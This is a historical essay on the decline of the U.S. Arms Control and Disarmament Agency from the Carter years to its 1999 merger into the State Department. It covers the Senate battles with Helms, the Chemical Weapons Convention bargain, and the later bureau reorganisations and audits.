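In 1977 Carter made Paul Warnke, a Washington lawyer who had been a senior Pentagon official, both director of ACDA and chief negotiator in the strategic talks. For the first time since Smith, ACDA's director led the most important negotiation. Warnke was also close to Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state.

Opponents of Carter's plans therefore concentrated on Warnke. Paul Nitze, who had helped negotiate SALT under Nixon, called Warnke's views "screwball", the insult that Robert Lovett had worried about in 1961. The Senate confirmed Warnke to both posts in separate votes, but by a smaller margin as negotiator. This was an early sign that the treaty might not get the two-thirds vote it would need.

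Warnke answered his critics forcefully, by Krepon's account, but by late 1978 he had decided that his presence would distract from the coming debate over ratifying SALT II, the second strategic arms treaty, and he resigned. Two directors followed him in little more than two years, first Seignious, a retired Army general, and then Ralph Earle. Krepon takes this turnover as a sign of decline for both ACDA and Carter's arms control programme. Carter signed SALT II in June 1979, but the Senate never approved it.

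Warnke's access to Vance had made him effective inside the government but had given him no leverage in the Senate. The Joint Chiefs had that leverage because Carter needed their support to win over doubtful senators, and they could ask for changes in the American position before giving it. Miller thinks the chiefs usually supported finished treaties because the government had already satisfied them. ACDA, which Miller calls "a weak player in its own game", could not bargain in the same way, because senators expected it to like any treaty and its approval would change few votes.

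### Reagan's directors and the question of capture

Ronald Reagan opposed SALT II when he took office. His first director, Eugene Rostow, was a Democrat who had served under Johnson and then led the Committee on the Present Danger, a group that campaigned against the treaty. Reagan forced him out in January 1983 despite his hard line on the Soviet Union. Democrats attacked Rostow's successor, Kenneth Adelman, as an enemy of arms control, and he was confirmed only after a tough fight.

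In the early Reagan years, Krepon writes, ACDA "usually lined up with deal-quashers at the Pentagon" against dealmakers at the State Department. This is the strongest evidence that the agency had been captured, meaning that people who opposed its founding purpose had taken control of it. Opponents could do this without changing the law, because the 1961 Act gave the president an adviser on arms control but did not require the adviser to support it. A president could appoint sceptics to the top posts, and they could then decide which studies to fund and what ACDA's representatives would say in meetings.

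If State proposed a limit on a missile and the Pentagon objected, an ACDA that favoured limits could support State with its own analysis or offer a better proposal. If ACDA sided with the Pentagon, the president would hear that even his arms control experts opposed the idea. An agency captured by opponents of its mission can therefore do that mission more harm than an inactive one would. Gerard Smith seems to have had this in mind in 1986, when he told the Christian Science Monitor that arms control sceptics, or maybe "heretics", now ran ACDA, and that its influence over the previous four years had been "nil, maybe negative".

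Adelman replied that the administration was only going against conventional wisdom. He argued that arms treaties did not guarantee peace or stability, and that SALT II had caused the United States to slacken its defence effort while the Soviet Union moved ahead. He counted it as an achievement that Moscow was now discussing real reductions in nuclear weapons. Tierney, who worked at ACDA under Reagan, credits Reagan's military build-up with bringing the Soviet Union back to negotiations. He also objects to the idea of an arms control advocate inside the government, because he sees treaties as only one means of protecting the country.

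The Heritage Foundation made the most detailed case for scepticism in a June 1989 report. It argued that a president needs advisers who can tell him to reject a bad agreement, and that the State Department was too anxious to please allies and Moscow. Its main example was a huge Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, which every department agreed violated the ABM Treaty. The Pentagon wanted to call the violation a material breach, meaning one serious enough to undo the treaty's basic guarantee. State and the Joint Chiefs wanted only to keep urging the Soviet government to comply.

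Graham, who defended the agency, makes nearly the same complaint about State. He also counts independent judgement on verification among ACDA's strengths, and by his account the staff who provided it got their own bureau in the early 1980s, under Rostow and Adelman. The sceptics cared about catching violations, and they left the agency better organised to do so.

It is hard to tell a strict expert from one who will never agree to anything, but it helps to ask what terms he would accept. In 1984 an interagency working group reported to Congress that no one could verify limits on anti-satellite weapons, because no one could distinguish a missile built to destroy satellites from an ordinary space launch. Other experts could test that claim, and a better sensor might solve the problem. Adelman's remark that treaties don't guarantee peace is true of every treaty, so no terms could ever meet that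 objection.

By that standard, the later record partly favours the sceptics. In December 1987, a year after Smith's complaint, Reagan signed a treaty that abolished a whole class of missiles and provided for on-site inspections. An administration opposed to any agreement would not have signed it. But the treaty is weaker evidence about ACDA, since a State Department official chaired the interagency group behind the talks. The charge of capture fits the first Reagan years best, and it rests mainly on Krepon and Smith, who had both served at ACDA under earlier presidents. A count of the positions ACDA took in interagency meetings would be better evidence than either side's recollections.

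By the end of the decade the agency's opinions mattered less anyway. The Heritage Foundation found that State, Defense and the Joint Chiefs "typically" overshadowed ACDA, which mostly gave technical support, though its representative chaired the interagency group on defence and space weapons. Nitze, now the secretary of state's senior adviser on arms control, had an office near the secretary's and chaired the experts' group at summits, of which ACDA's director was a member. The foundation proposed strengthening ACDA by giving it State's arms control staff and all the negotiating delegations. Conservatives now found the agency useful, but six years later they were calling for its abolition.

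### The un-group and the Chemical Weapons Convention

Krepon says that ACDA stabilised under its last two directors of the period, William Burns and Ronald Lehman. Under George H. W. Bush, Lehman had every formal right a director could expect. He took part in National Security Council discussions of arms control, and he or his deputy attended the committee of deputy heads of departments. ACDA's assistant directors sat on the main working committee below it.

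Officials made most of the real decisions outside ACDA. The Stimson Center's *Does the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency Have a Future?* describes an informal committee, the "un-group", whose members accompanied and supported Secretary of State James Baker in his negotiations and could decide matters on the spot. When ACDA's director attended, he outranked the other members, who were usually assistant secretaries, but according to the Center's reports neither he nor his deputy had much influence. The group existed to help Baker reach agreements, so an assistant secretary who could speak for him probably had more influence than a director who could not.

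During the same years ACDA did much of the work on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which banned a whole category of weapons. The Stimson Center credits the agency with taking the lead in framing American options and supporting the negotiators. ACDA also designed better safeguards for the Non-Proliferation Treaty and promoted measures to reduce tension between the two Koreas.

These successes came in a part of the field that the White House had left to ACDA. When Nixon took the strategic talks away from the agency in 1973, it continued to lead the American side in the multilateral disarmament conference in Geneva. Luther Carter doubted that it would be allowed to keep that role if those talks ever approached an important agreement. The conference's successor produced the Chemical Weapons Convention nearly 20 years later, with ACDA still doing much of the American work. Slow talks that rarely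 interest a president suit a small agency with a long institutional memory, but they also give it few chances to impress him.

### The warning signs

Anyone watching ACDA between 1969 and 1992 could have seen its standing fall without access to a single secret document. The Stimson Center listed several symptoms in December 1992, and others had appeared earlier:

- **Negotiating posts.** The White House took the strategic talks away in 1973. Carter gave them back to Warnke, but by 1992 most arms control ambassadors worked for the State Department.
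- **Support for negotiators.** State was also beginning to take over the coordination of "backstopping", the work in Washington that supplies a delegation with instructions and analysis.
- **Rival advisers.** The most influential arms control advisers under Reagan and Bush worked at State.
- **Vacant and short-lived jobs.** Carter had three directors in four years. By 1992 ACDA found it more and more difficult to recruit for its top jobs.
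- **Research money.** Outside research took the deepest cut in 1973, and the agency's ability to pay for research declined markedly after the 1970s.
- **Foreign governments.** When they had important business to discuss, they were less and less likely to bring it to ACDA.

Foreign diplomats may have been the best judges of ACDA's influence, because they needed to find whoever could deliver an agreement. In a telephone call in May 1971, while Smith was still officially the chief American negotiator, Dobrynin assured Kissinger, "We know who is boss." The remark was a sign of ACDA's weakness but not of when it would close, since the agency lasted another 28 years.

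ACDA's budget was a poor guide to its health. The Stimson Center noted modest recent increases in funding but judged that the agency's bureaucratic health had been deteriorating for 14 years. That puts the start of the decline in 1978, the year Warnke resigned.

Losing a negotiating post also hurt ACDA less in 1973 than in 1992. The next president after 1973 who wanted an ambitious treaty turned to ACDA's director to negotiate it. By 1992 State had its own ambassadors, advisers and specialists, so a new president could pursue arms control without ACDA.

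## Deciding whether to fight abolition or bargain, 1993 to 1999

When Bill Clinton took office in January 1993, the State Department had already recommended dismantling ACDA. Clinton kept the agency that year and again in 1995. In 1997 he agreed to merge it into State, and John Holum, its last director, decided to bargain over the terms instead of fighting the merger.

### Abolish, absorb or rejuvenate

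State's recommendation came from State 2000, a study of the department's own organisation. Ledogar says in his ADST oral history that the study put each group of bureaus under an under secretary. The under secretary for international security had only the Politico-Military Bureau to run as long as ACDA stayed separate, so State wanted ACDA's staff. Ledogar places the study under President George H. W. Bush, while an editor's note dates its adoption to 1993, under Clinton's first secretary of state, Warren Christopher. Ledogar is probably right, because a January 1993 opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, *Arms Proliferation Grows, But Where Are Controls?*, already mentions State's advice, along with similar advice from a private commission.

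Senator Orrin Hatch, a Republican from Utah, wanted to close the agency. His bill of 9 June, the U.S. Senate's *S. 1085* (1993), would have divided some of its functions between State and Defense. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills, expected about 30 of ACDA's 220 employees to move with those functions, another 90 to receive severance pay, and the remaining 100 to find other federal jobs or retire. State wanted to acquire ACDA's specialists, but the bill would have dispersed most of them.

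Others wanted to strengthen ACDA as an independent agency. In *Legislation to Strengthen and Revitalize the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*, Lantos (1993) announced a House bill to do this, two weeks before Hatch introduced his. The Los Angeles Times article proposed a smaller, specialised agency for research and technical support, which might leave negotiations to the State Department.

| Option | Who backed it in 1992 and 1993 | Main reason |
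|---|---|---|
| Abolish | Hatch and two other Republican senators | Other departments already did the work |
| Absorb into State | The State Department and a private commission | One under secretary could direct all security work |
| Rejuvenate | ACDA's inspector general, the Stimson Center, and Democrats in the House | Other departments would neglect non-proliferation and the carrying out of treaties |

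Supporters and opponents of abolition drew on the same evidence. Hatch (1994), in *ACDA'S TROUBLED PAST AND FUTURE*, quoted the inspector general's criticism of how the agency had handled each of its five legal duties. On research, the inspector general concluded that ACDA had never been able to build up the knowledge Congress asked for in 1961, but still recommended revitalising the agency around technical problems, such as dismantling the former Soviet arsenal. According to Tierney, hundreds of experts gave the inspector general "no consensus" on what ACDA should do or whether the government needed such an agency. Hatch also quoted the Stimson Center on ACDA's decline, though the Center's study warned against abolition.

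The new administration held an interagency review in 1993. By Graham's account, the office of the secretary of defense and the Department of Energy supported a stronger, independent ACDA. The White House, the CIA and the Joint Chiefs' office were neutral but friendly, and only State dissented. Graham does not explain why the Pentagon helped an agency it had so often opposed. The Pentagon may have preferred having a weak ACDA in interagency debates to having the State Department as the only voice for arms control.

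GAO's *ACDA Revitalization* (1993) reports that Clinton followed two independent studies that favoured a strengthened, independent agency. Clinton's *Letter to Congressional Leaders Transmitting a Report* (1994) dates his decision to 3 July 1993. Graham thinks the other departments saved ACDA, because its support in Congress had cooled. Mendelsohn's *Clinton Announces Reorganization Plan, ACDA To Lose Independent Status* credits the Democratic Congress, which passed the 1994 revision of the Act. On either account, ACDA's survival depended on the support of people who could change their minds or be voted out of office.

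### The case for merging ACDA into State

A person could favour the merger and still care about arms control. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Foreign Policy Agency Reorganization in the 105th Congress*, supporters of consolidation included former secretary of state Lawrence Eagleburger and former national security adviser Brent Scowcroft. Supporters made four main arguments.

The end of the Cold War also ended the long negotiations with Moscow that had occupied much of ACDA's time. Carrying out the treaties now required inspectors and engineers. Congress and the president created a separate On-Site Inspection Agency to have American inspectors check foreign weapons sites, and by 1994 it had more than 1,000 professionals.

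Other departments also employed arms control experts. Hatch counted more than 65 professionals working on arms control in the office of the secretary of defense, more than 300 people in the Air Force and about 100 on the CIA's arms control staff. The State Department had more people working on arms control than ACDA did. Hatch estimated that closing ACDA would cut the government's spending on arms control by only about 10 per cent.

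Hatch read the Senate his ten favourites from ACDA's own list of 62 activities and accomplishments. The last was an inspection of Antarctica, where an earlier ACDA team had found a shotgun and a flare pistol at a French research station. He admitted that the agency had contributed to the Chemical Weapons Convention and to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

The third argument was that authority was divided. If ACDA and State disagreed, only the president could settle it, and an ambassador might hear two American policies. The division also made ACDA's own work harder. Dean Rust, who spent about 25 years at ACDA, told ADST that he often had to persuade an officer in State's Politico-Military Bureau and then hope that officer could persuade the diplomat responsible for the country concerned. After the merger, he said, he could approach the diplomat himself, and "they listened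 to us."

Finally, a secretary of state who cared about arms control could do more for it than the head of a small agency. Holum made this case on the agency's last day, when he told reporters that Madeleine Albright, who had succeeded Christopher in 1997, strongly supported arms control. According to the USIS Washington File's *Holum on State, ACDA Integration, March 31* (1999), he suggested that the merger might have resulted from ACDA's success, because its work had become more central to foreign policy.

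Hatch's figures show that other departments had people with the right skills, but not that those people would side with ACDA in an argument. A secretary's goodwill is also temporary. Rust, like Graham, saw a danger that inside State an issue would be "dead" once the secretary sided with a regional bureau. ACDA's directors had seldom gone to the president against the secretary, but Rust thought the right to do so sometimes mattered. Although he had reminded worried colleagues that human rights and drugs had no separate agencies, he still considered an independent ACDA the better arrangement. Ledogar also favored independence at about the time ACDA closed, though he called it a close decision.

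The savings were small and depended on losing staff. Hatch promised $171 million by 1998 because most of ACDA's employees would leave rather than move to another department. Under the 1997 plan, the government chose to keep nearly all of them, and their expertise, instead of saving money. Government Executive's *State to Swallow USIA, ACDA* (1997) reports that Elaine Kamarck, Vice President Al Gore's policy adviser, warned that the plan would not save much. Two years later, the official in charge said that the total number of jobs would not fall, according to the magazine's *Less Reform Than Meets the Eye* (1999).

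### Why the Heritage Foundation changed its advice

In 1989 the Heritage Foundation wanted to move the State Department's arms control work into ACDA, but in February 1995 Tierney, writing for the same foundation, proposed abolishing ACDA.

The most obvious change was the collapse of the Soviet Union. The 1989 paper was about how to bargain with Moscow. Tierney thought the treaties negotiated under Reagan and Bush left too little negotiating to justify an agency that cost $61.2 million a year.

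The presidency had also changed parties. In 1989 a Republican president chose ACDA's director, so a stronger ACDA could help him restrain a State Department that the foundation considered too eager for concessions. By 1995 the director worked for a Democrat who had promised to revitalise the agency. Tierney does not give the change of president as a reason for abolition, though he presents abolition as an answer to the voters' demand for smaller government in November 1994. He also objected to any official advocate for arms control, whereas Baker Spring and Michael Lind's 1989 paper had treated ACDA mainly as a source of technical advice.

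The Heritage Foundation still distrusted State. Tierney warned against creating a "super" State Department and wanted to split ACDA's work among three departments. State would take negotiations, Defense would carry out existing treaties, and Energy would handle nuclear testing and technical questions about nuclear agreements. He also proposed two bipartisan commissions, one on verification and one on non-proliferation, outside the departments and their "institutional biases". So even he thought that people judging whether another country had cheated should not work for the diplomats who dealt with that country. The 1999 merger instead gave ACDA's work to State, which neither Heritage paper had wanted.

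### How a Senate minority saved ACDA in 1995

Republicans won control of both houses of Congress in November 1994, and Jesse Helms of North Carolina became chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. State Department officials tried again, this time proposing to absorb ACDA, the Agency for International Development (AID), which ran foreign aid, and the United States Information Agency (USIA), which explained American policy to foreign audiences. Gore was reviewing the whole government to make it work better and cost less. Tierney reports that Gore's rejection of the plan became public on 3 February 1995.

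Helms took up the idea on 15 March. His bill would have abolished all three agencies and created an "America Desk" at State to ensure that foreign policy served American interests. Holum fought it with support from Clinton and Gore. In July, Clinton (1995) told Congress in *Letter to Congressional Leaders Transmitting the Report* that sound policy required "an independent, specialized, and technically competent" agency.

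On 1 August Helms's supporters tried to end debate on the bill and move towards a final vote. Voteview's *104th Congress > Senate > Vote 345* (1995) records 55 votes in favour and 45 against, but the motion failed because Senate rules required 60.

Helms then held up other business, and by December his committee was sitting on 18 nominations for ambassador and START II, a treaty with Russia to reduce nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times' *Ambassadors, Treaty Swiftly Approved* reports that he released them after a deal with Democrats on reorganising the State Department. As part of the bargaining, he also gave the committee until 30 April 1996 to deal with the Chemical Weapons Convention. According to the Congressional Record, the treaty would then go to the full Senate even if the committee had done nothing.

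The Senate's version of the bill, adopted on 14 December, called for $1.7 billion in savings but did not require the president to abolish any agency. After negotiations with the House, the bill required him to abolish one agency of his choice. The Congressional Research Service reports that most people assumed it would be ACDA. Clinton vetoed the bill in April 1996, and the House could not override the veto.

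Holum had won, but the episode showed that ACDA was the easiest of the three agencies to give up. Helms had also found that he could get further by withholding things the administration wanted than by trying to pass a bill.

### The treaty Clinton needed

The Chemical Weapons Convention was due to take effect on 29 April 1997, with or without the United States. The United States would have the most influence over how the new inspection system worked if it joined as an original member. But the Senate had not voted on the treaty when Clinton won his second term in November 1996, and Helms strongly opposed it.

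In 1995, a minority of 45 senators had been enough to stop Helms's bill and save ACDA. That minority could not get the treaty approved. Clinton now needed a two-thirds vote, which 34 senators could deny him, and a chairman willing to bring the treaty out of committee.

On 29 January 1997 Helms wrote to Trent Lott, the Senate majority leader, who had co-sponsored Hatch's bill to abolish ACDA. The Spokesman-Review's *Helms Plans To Use Chemical-Arms Ban As Bargaining Chip* (1997) reports that Helms wanted Republican priorities, including reorganising State and reforming the United Nations, dealt with before the chemical weapons treaty. In *Letter from Helms to Lott*, he also demanded more hearings and insisted that the Senate resolve his concerns before considering the treaty.

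### Negotiate or fight

According to Graham, the White House told Holum in December 1996 that ACDA's "independent box" had to disappear. Senior State officials and some of the agency's longest-standing supporters in Congress told him the same. Holum asked his closest advisers whether to negotiate or fight, and all of them favoured negotiating.

The Pentagon and the Department of Energy supported ACDA's independence in 1993, and the president and vice president supported Holum in 1995. By the end of 1996, Graham writes, ACDA had no support in the White House or the rest of the executive branch, and outside groups showed limited interest. A public campaign would have needed someone to lead it in Congress or plead with Clinton, and nobody was available.

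The vacancies were almost as serious. All four of ACDA's assistant directors, who ran its bureaus, had left by early 1997. Their successors needed the Senate's approval, and Holum says in *Looking Back* that it was clear Helms would "simply sit on ACDA appointments". Helms could leave the agency with nobody senior enough to argue its case in interagency meetings, without changing the law or the budget.

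Helms was one of several causes. Ledogar recalls that the best people began leaving after the 1994 elections because they saw no future at ACDA, and few outsiders wanted a senior post there. Spurgeon Keeny, whom Nixon's White House had forced out of the agency in 1973, writes in the Arms Control Association's *In Memoriam* that the Clinton administration had also delayed appointments and often left ACDA out of interagency work. If Clinton had filled the posts while Democrats still controlled the Senate, Helms would have had fewer vacancies to exploit.

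Fighting also carried a particular risk for ACDA, whose staff had done much of the work on the Chemical Weapons Convention. If they had persuaded Clinton to defy Helms and the Senate had then rejected or ignored the treaty, the agency would have lost one of its main achievements. The agency might still have been abolished, because Congress could have written a merger law without consulting them. Mendelsohn feared that Congress would give arms control an even smaller role than the administration would.

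Holum's staff based ACDA's opening proposal on the Senate's 1961 bill, which would have put the agency inside the State Department. They hoped to keep some independence there, including a separate voice at National Security Council meetings.

Holum kept open the option of asking Clinton to leave ACDA independent if State offered poor terms. Clinton would make the final decision from a paper listing several options, and ACDA's officials knew that an independent ACDA would be one of them. Graham calls such an appeal a possible "last-ditch stand".

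The threat was weak because the White House had already said what it wanted. But Albright was keen to give the president a recommendation that everyone supported. A dissent from ACDA would have prevented that and perhaps caused trouble among the treaty's supporters. Holum could therefore bargain with his agreement, even though he was unlikely to win a fight.

He used it on the last disputed point, whether the new under secretary could take a disagreement with the secretary to the president. State's negotiators found the idea shocking. In *Revisiting Arms Control Organization, Again*, Holum describes raising it with Albright in her car on the way to a White House meeting. He told her that if they could settle it, the reorganisation would be "a friendly merger rather than a hostile takeover". At the meeting they took opposite sides. On the way back she said that had worked well and agreed to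 the plan.

ACDA was probably right to bargain, given the situation in December 1996. The best argument for fighting is AID's experience. Helms disliked AID at least as much as he disliked ACDA, but its administrator, Brian Atwood, fought the merger in 1995 and 1996 and kept defending AID's independence in 1997. AID remained a separate agency under the secretary of state's authority. But AID had about 7,800 employees and contractors, and programmes in about 100 countries, so absorbing it would have been far more disruptive than absorbing ACDA, which had about 250 people and did most of its work in Washington and Geneva.

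Holum's team might have done better to insist on written guarantees before the deal became public. The White House needed an agreement before the Senate voted on the treaty, and had much less reason to hurry afterwards. Graham says the negotiators achieved nearly all their aims by 18 April, but the formal documents took a long time. When ACDA requested a presidential directive, the White House asked why Clinton's announcement was not enough.

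### From the announcement to the law

On 17 April 1997 the Senate's leaders said they would schedule a debate on the Chemical Weapons Convention. The next day the White House announced that ACDA and the U.S. Information Agency would merge into the State Department. The Senate approved the treaty on 24 April, five days before it took effect.

The administration had planned to complete ACDA's merger within a year, but the merger required a law. The House and Senate passed their versions in June, the Senate by 90 votes to 5. The bill then stalled because House Republicans had attached abortion-related restrictions on funding for family planning groups abroad, and Clinton threatened to veto it. By Rust's account there was no real opposition in Congress to the merger itself, so the delay only postponed ACDA's closure by a year.

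In the meantime, State and ACDA began to combine. In December 1997 Albright made Holum acting under secretary of state for arms control and international security, while he remained director of ACDA. On 21 October 1998 Clinton vetoed the bill with the abortion restrictions and signed a large spending bill that included the reorganisation. The law abolished ACDA by 1 April 1999, gave its functions to the secretary of state and created a permanent under secretary's post for the work.

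ACDA closed at the start of 1 April 1999. The day before, Holum had acknowledged the staff's "considerable unhappiness", according to Government Executive's *Federal agency disappears into the night* (1999). Nobody lost a job. Rust and his colleagues had T-shirts printed with the caption "She went before her time" and a picture of an ocean liner named ACDA sinking into a sea named State Department.

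### A price for the treaty or a reform by consent

In April 1997 neither the White House nor Helms would admit to a trade. Clinton said there was "no linkage", as Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Reorganises Foreign Policy Structure* (1997) reports, and Kamarck called the timing "only coincidence". Clinton's press secretary, Mike McCurry, conceded that the plan created "a different environment" for the Senate's consideration of other issues. Helms also denied a connection, though his spokesman claimed "a huge victory" and said they had conceded nothing on chemical weapons.

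ACDA's officials later explained the decision in different ways:

| Witness | Position at the time | Why ACDA lost its independence | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graham | Former general counsel and member of ACDA's negotiating team | Helms could hold up the treaty, and ACDA's support had gone | White House message in December 1996, talks until 18 April 1997 |
| Rust | Senior non-proliferation specialist, outside the first talks | The White House made a deal to get the treaty to the Senate floor | Secret talks with Congress from February to April 1997 |
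| Ledogar | Ambassador in Geneva | It was part of the price paid to Helms | Decline began before the 1994 elections |
| Holum | Director | Helms would block appointments, and Albright offered good terms | The issue returned in 1997 |

The accounts partly answer different questions. Graham, Rust and Ledogar explain why the White House gave up an agency it had defended. When Holum told Disarmament Diplomacy's readers that the merger was "happening by consent", he was explaining why ACDA cooperated. His advisers consented to the terms, but only after the White House had told them that ACDA would lose its independence. Rust was not in that small group, and he remembers Holum calling the senior staff together to break the news.

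Holum also had reasons to avoid the subject of the treaty. He was asking Helms's committee to confirm him as under secretary when he told it that he had fought the restructuring in 1995 and agreed to it in 1997 (Holum 1999, *US Congressional Confirmation Hearings*). But in his articles of 2005 and 2013, long after he had left office, he still did not say the merger was made in exchange for the treaty, and by 2013 he considered the merger a failure.

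The official explanation is hard to reconcile with Clinton's letter of July 1995, 21 months before the announcement, in which he told Congress that good policy required an independent agency. Kamarck answered that State had needed to reform itself before it could absorb other agencies. Yet in late 1998 the Congressional Research Service reported that many people on both sides of the debate still thought the department was badly managed. Bruce Gregory, who served on an official commission advising USIA, told ADST that Clinton confirmed in his memoirs that the administration had needed the committee's support for the treaty.

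The treaty best explains why the White House stopped resisting and why the announcement came when it did, but it was not the only cause. State had wanted to take over ACDA since before Clinton took office. Without the April 1997 deadline, ACDA might have lasted a few more years, though with empty posts and few supporters.

Whether the merger was a response to Helms's demand depends on when the White House decided on it. Rust's secret talks began in February, after Helms's letter, which suggests that it was. If Graham is right about December, the White House had decided to give up ACDA's independence at least four weeks before Helms wrote to Lott. By Graham's chronology, ACDA's director already knew of that decision when Albright told Helms's committee on 8 January that she had an "open mind" about consolidation.

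## Protecting the work after the merger into the State Department

ACDA's negotiators had given up the agency's independence, so they tried to write its most useful powers into the State Department's rules. In its April 1997 plan, which the Acronym Institute published, the White House promised that "ACDA's unique advocacy role will be preserved". Over the next 20 months, officials wrote that promise into two documents.

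The first was Presidential Decision Directive 65 of 23 June 1998. FAS's *Foreign Affairs Reorganization* (1998) explains that it amended an order from Clinton's first day in office and gave the new under secretary for arms control a place at certain meetings. The second, the State Department's *Reorganization Plan and Report* (1998), went to Congress on 30 December and dealt with bureaus and staff. Graham, who helped negotiate the safeguards, gives the fullest account of their terms.

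| Safeguard | What ACDA obtained | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Seat and separate voice at National Security Council meetings | An invitation to every meeting on arms control, non-proliferation or disarmament. The under secretary's dissent alone could send an issue to the president. | The George W. Bush administration had no interest in it. By 2013 it had lapsed in practice. |
| Memoranda to the president | The secretary of state had to forward them, but could add comments. | By 2013 this had lapsed too. |
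| Separate bureaus | One bureau for arms control and one for non-proliferation | State merged them in 2005. |
| Independent verification staff | An office attached to the under secretary | Congress made it a bureau in 2000. State combined it with arms control in 2010. |
| Dedicated lawyers | An associate legal adviser, whose opinion the under secretary could use even against State's chief lawyer | By 2013 Holum thought ACDA's old legal office, with its records of past negotiations, was probably beyond recovery. |
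| Leadership of interagency groups | State chaired the non-proliferation group. White House staff chaired the arms control group, but had to call a meeting if State asked. | By 2008 Graham was asking Congress to restore it. |

The seat and the memoranda were meant to replace the director's direct access. If the secretary favoured a nuclear deal with a friendly country, and the under secretary thought it would encourage other countries to build nuclear weapons, the president would receive the under secretary's memorandum with the secretary's reply attached. No other official at State below the secretary had the right to send the president such a memorandum.

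The value of both rights depended on the president's interest in using them. Graham quotes the directive as saying that the under secretary "shall be invited". According to a State Department (2000) fact sheet from near the end of Clinton's term, the under secretary attended "at the direction of the President". A later president could also replace Clinton's directive without asking Congress.

Albright and Holum agreed to put all of the State Department's arms control work under the new under secretary, but the European Bureau won an exception before ACDA closed. It refused to hand over the talks on adapting the treaty that limited tanks and other conventional forces in Europe, because the talks were closely tied to NATO enlargement. After long negotiations, the bureau kept the lead on the talks until a review in 1999.

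### What the merger changed for the staff

ACDA's employees kept their jobs, rank and pay grade, according to Government Executive. Dean Rust, the non-proliferation specialist, spent eight to ten weeks in the summer of 1997 on a task force that had to find places for about 200 people from ACDA and another 50 or 60 from State's Politico-Military Bureau.

Rust found State's regional desks easier to deal with after the merger, but he told ADST that his work became much narrower. At ACDA he might try to influence 15 topics in a week, whereas State made him choose between nuclear export rules and treaties such as the NPT, although he knew both subjects well. He didn't much mind because he planned to retire in a few years, but a younger specialist would have had less chance to learn the whole field.

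The specialists could also no longer appeal beyond the secretary of state. In the briefing on ACDA's last day, published by the USIS Washington File, Holum said the agency had tended to state its separate view by reflex. He said an under secretary would have to save his disagreements for important issues, because opposing the secretary was "a bigger step now".

One of Holum's examples shows what the old habit could achieve. In the 1980s and 1990s, American aid to Pakistan depended on the president certifying that the country did not have a nuclear weapon. ACDA argued that the president could no longer certify this. State resisted in order to protect relations with Pakistan, but President George H. W. Bush eventually agreed with ACDA.

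Between 2005 and 2007 the government faced a similar choice over India, which had nuclear weapons and had never joined the NPT. State's non-proliferation experts argued that a nuclear cooperation agreement would make the treaty look like a tool for use against America's adversaries. State's leaders wanted closer ties with India, and the argument never left the department. Holum concedes that an independent voice would almost certainly not have stopped the agreement, but he thinks it might have won better terms, such as an Indian commitment to give up nuclear weapons eventually. That seems optimistic, since India had strong reasons to refuse and the president would have chosen the person arguing for those terms.

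### Why Congress rescued the verification staff

ACDA's negotiators settled for a verification office because they thought they could not get a separate bureau at State like the one ACDA had.

Jesse Helms, who had campaigned to close ACDA, objected that this was too weak. On 24 February 1999, he and Joseph Biden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, wrote to Clinton. They warned that officials would treat verification as "a second-order priority" and asked for a bureau under its own assistant secretary. Their letter appears in the committee's *Fiscal Year 2000 Foreign Affairs Budget and Embassy Security* (1999). Congress created the bureau by law the following year.

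Senators on both sides of the arms control debate supported verification. Those who distrusted arms control wanted someone to catch cheats, and those who supported it needed to show that a treaty was enforceable. The other safeguards mattered mainly to people who already wanted more arms control, and no one like Helms protected them.

### John Bolton and the quarrel among the bureaus

The new arrangement had been in place for only 20 months when George W. Bush became president in January 2001. Bush chose John Bolton to lead the under secretary's office, which officials call "T", and the bureaus beneath it, known as the T bureaus. In Holum's words, Bolton "made no secret of his disdain for formal arms control".

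Bolton's appointment fitted the president's policy. According to Graham, the administration in its first years rejected the ABM Treaty, stopped work on a verification system for the treaty banning biological weapons, and dropped the effort to ratify the comprehensive test ban. An under secretary with a seat at every meeting could still have argued for these agreements, but Bolton did not want to.

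The Arms Control Association's *Reorganization Run Amok*, which Rust wrote after retiring from the Nonproliferation Bureau in September 2005, describes the effect on the staff. Bolton distrusted that bureau because it sometimes disagreed with him, and he encouraged the arms control and verification bureaus as they began to take over parts of its work. State sometimes sent four representatives to a single interagency meeting. At an NPT meeting in 2004, five American officials gave statements, and two of the statements were embarrassingly repetitive.

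State's inspector general examined the three bureaus that year and found unclear lines of authority and uneven workloads. The Nonproliferation Bureau had too much work, while some staff in the Arms Control Bureau were embarrassed by how little they had. The inspector general recommended merging those two bureaus and giving the verification bureau a narrower role.

Rust agreed about the verification bureau but thought the merger was a serious mistake. In his view "the problem was not structural", because Bolton could have ended the quarrels by deciding who was responsible for what. If the Arms Control Bureau really had too little work, State could have given it some of the neighbouring bureau's work, such as securing what was left of the Soviet Union's weapons programmes.

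State merged the bureaus anyway and enlarged the verification bureau. Secretary of State Colin Powell approved the merger in December 2004, and his successor, Condoleezza Rice, announced it on 29 July 2005. Robert Joseph, who had replaced Bolton, set up the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation (ISN) on 13 September, a day after State finished consulting Congress, and three of the new bureau's offices had no employees.

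A panel of political appointees then chose the acting heads of ISN's 12 offices. For five of the offices, it chose people who were not career civil servants from the merged bureaus, passing over some who had more than 20 years' experience. Rust cites a Washington Post report in which an official said that some career staff lost influence because their superiors saw them as "disloyal".

### What the auditors found

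Rust had worked in one of the merged bureaus, so he was hardly neutral, but government auditors reached similar conclusions about how State had carried out the merger. For GAO's *State Department* (2009), they compared staffing in the affected bureaus before and after the merger and interviewed every member of the panel.

| | 2004 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaus | 3 | 2 |
| Offices and functions | 30 | 26 |
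| All staff positions | 440 | 434 |
| Senior executives | 27 | 20 |
| All higher-ranking staff, including senior executives | 91 | 100 |
| Civil service posts | 312 | 308 |
| Civil service posts vacant | 10% | 17% |
| Foreign Service posts | 48 | 43 |
| Foreign Service posts vacant | 17% | 28% |

State had told Congress that the merger would focus the bureaus on new threats, make them more efficient, reduce top-heavy management and end overlap. It created offices to counter terrorism with weapons of mass destruction and to intercept illicit shipments. But it had never defined "top-heavy" or "inefficient", so it could not show that it had fixed either problem. It also had not written the bureaus' responsibilities into its manual, even ten years after ACDA closed. Staff were still complaining of overlap in April 2009.

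GAO lists eight practices that help government mergers succeed, such as involving employees and setting measurable goals. State followed one, partly followed two and neglected five. The panel's chairman said its members had known nothing about these practices.

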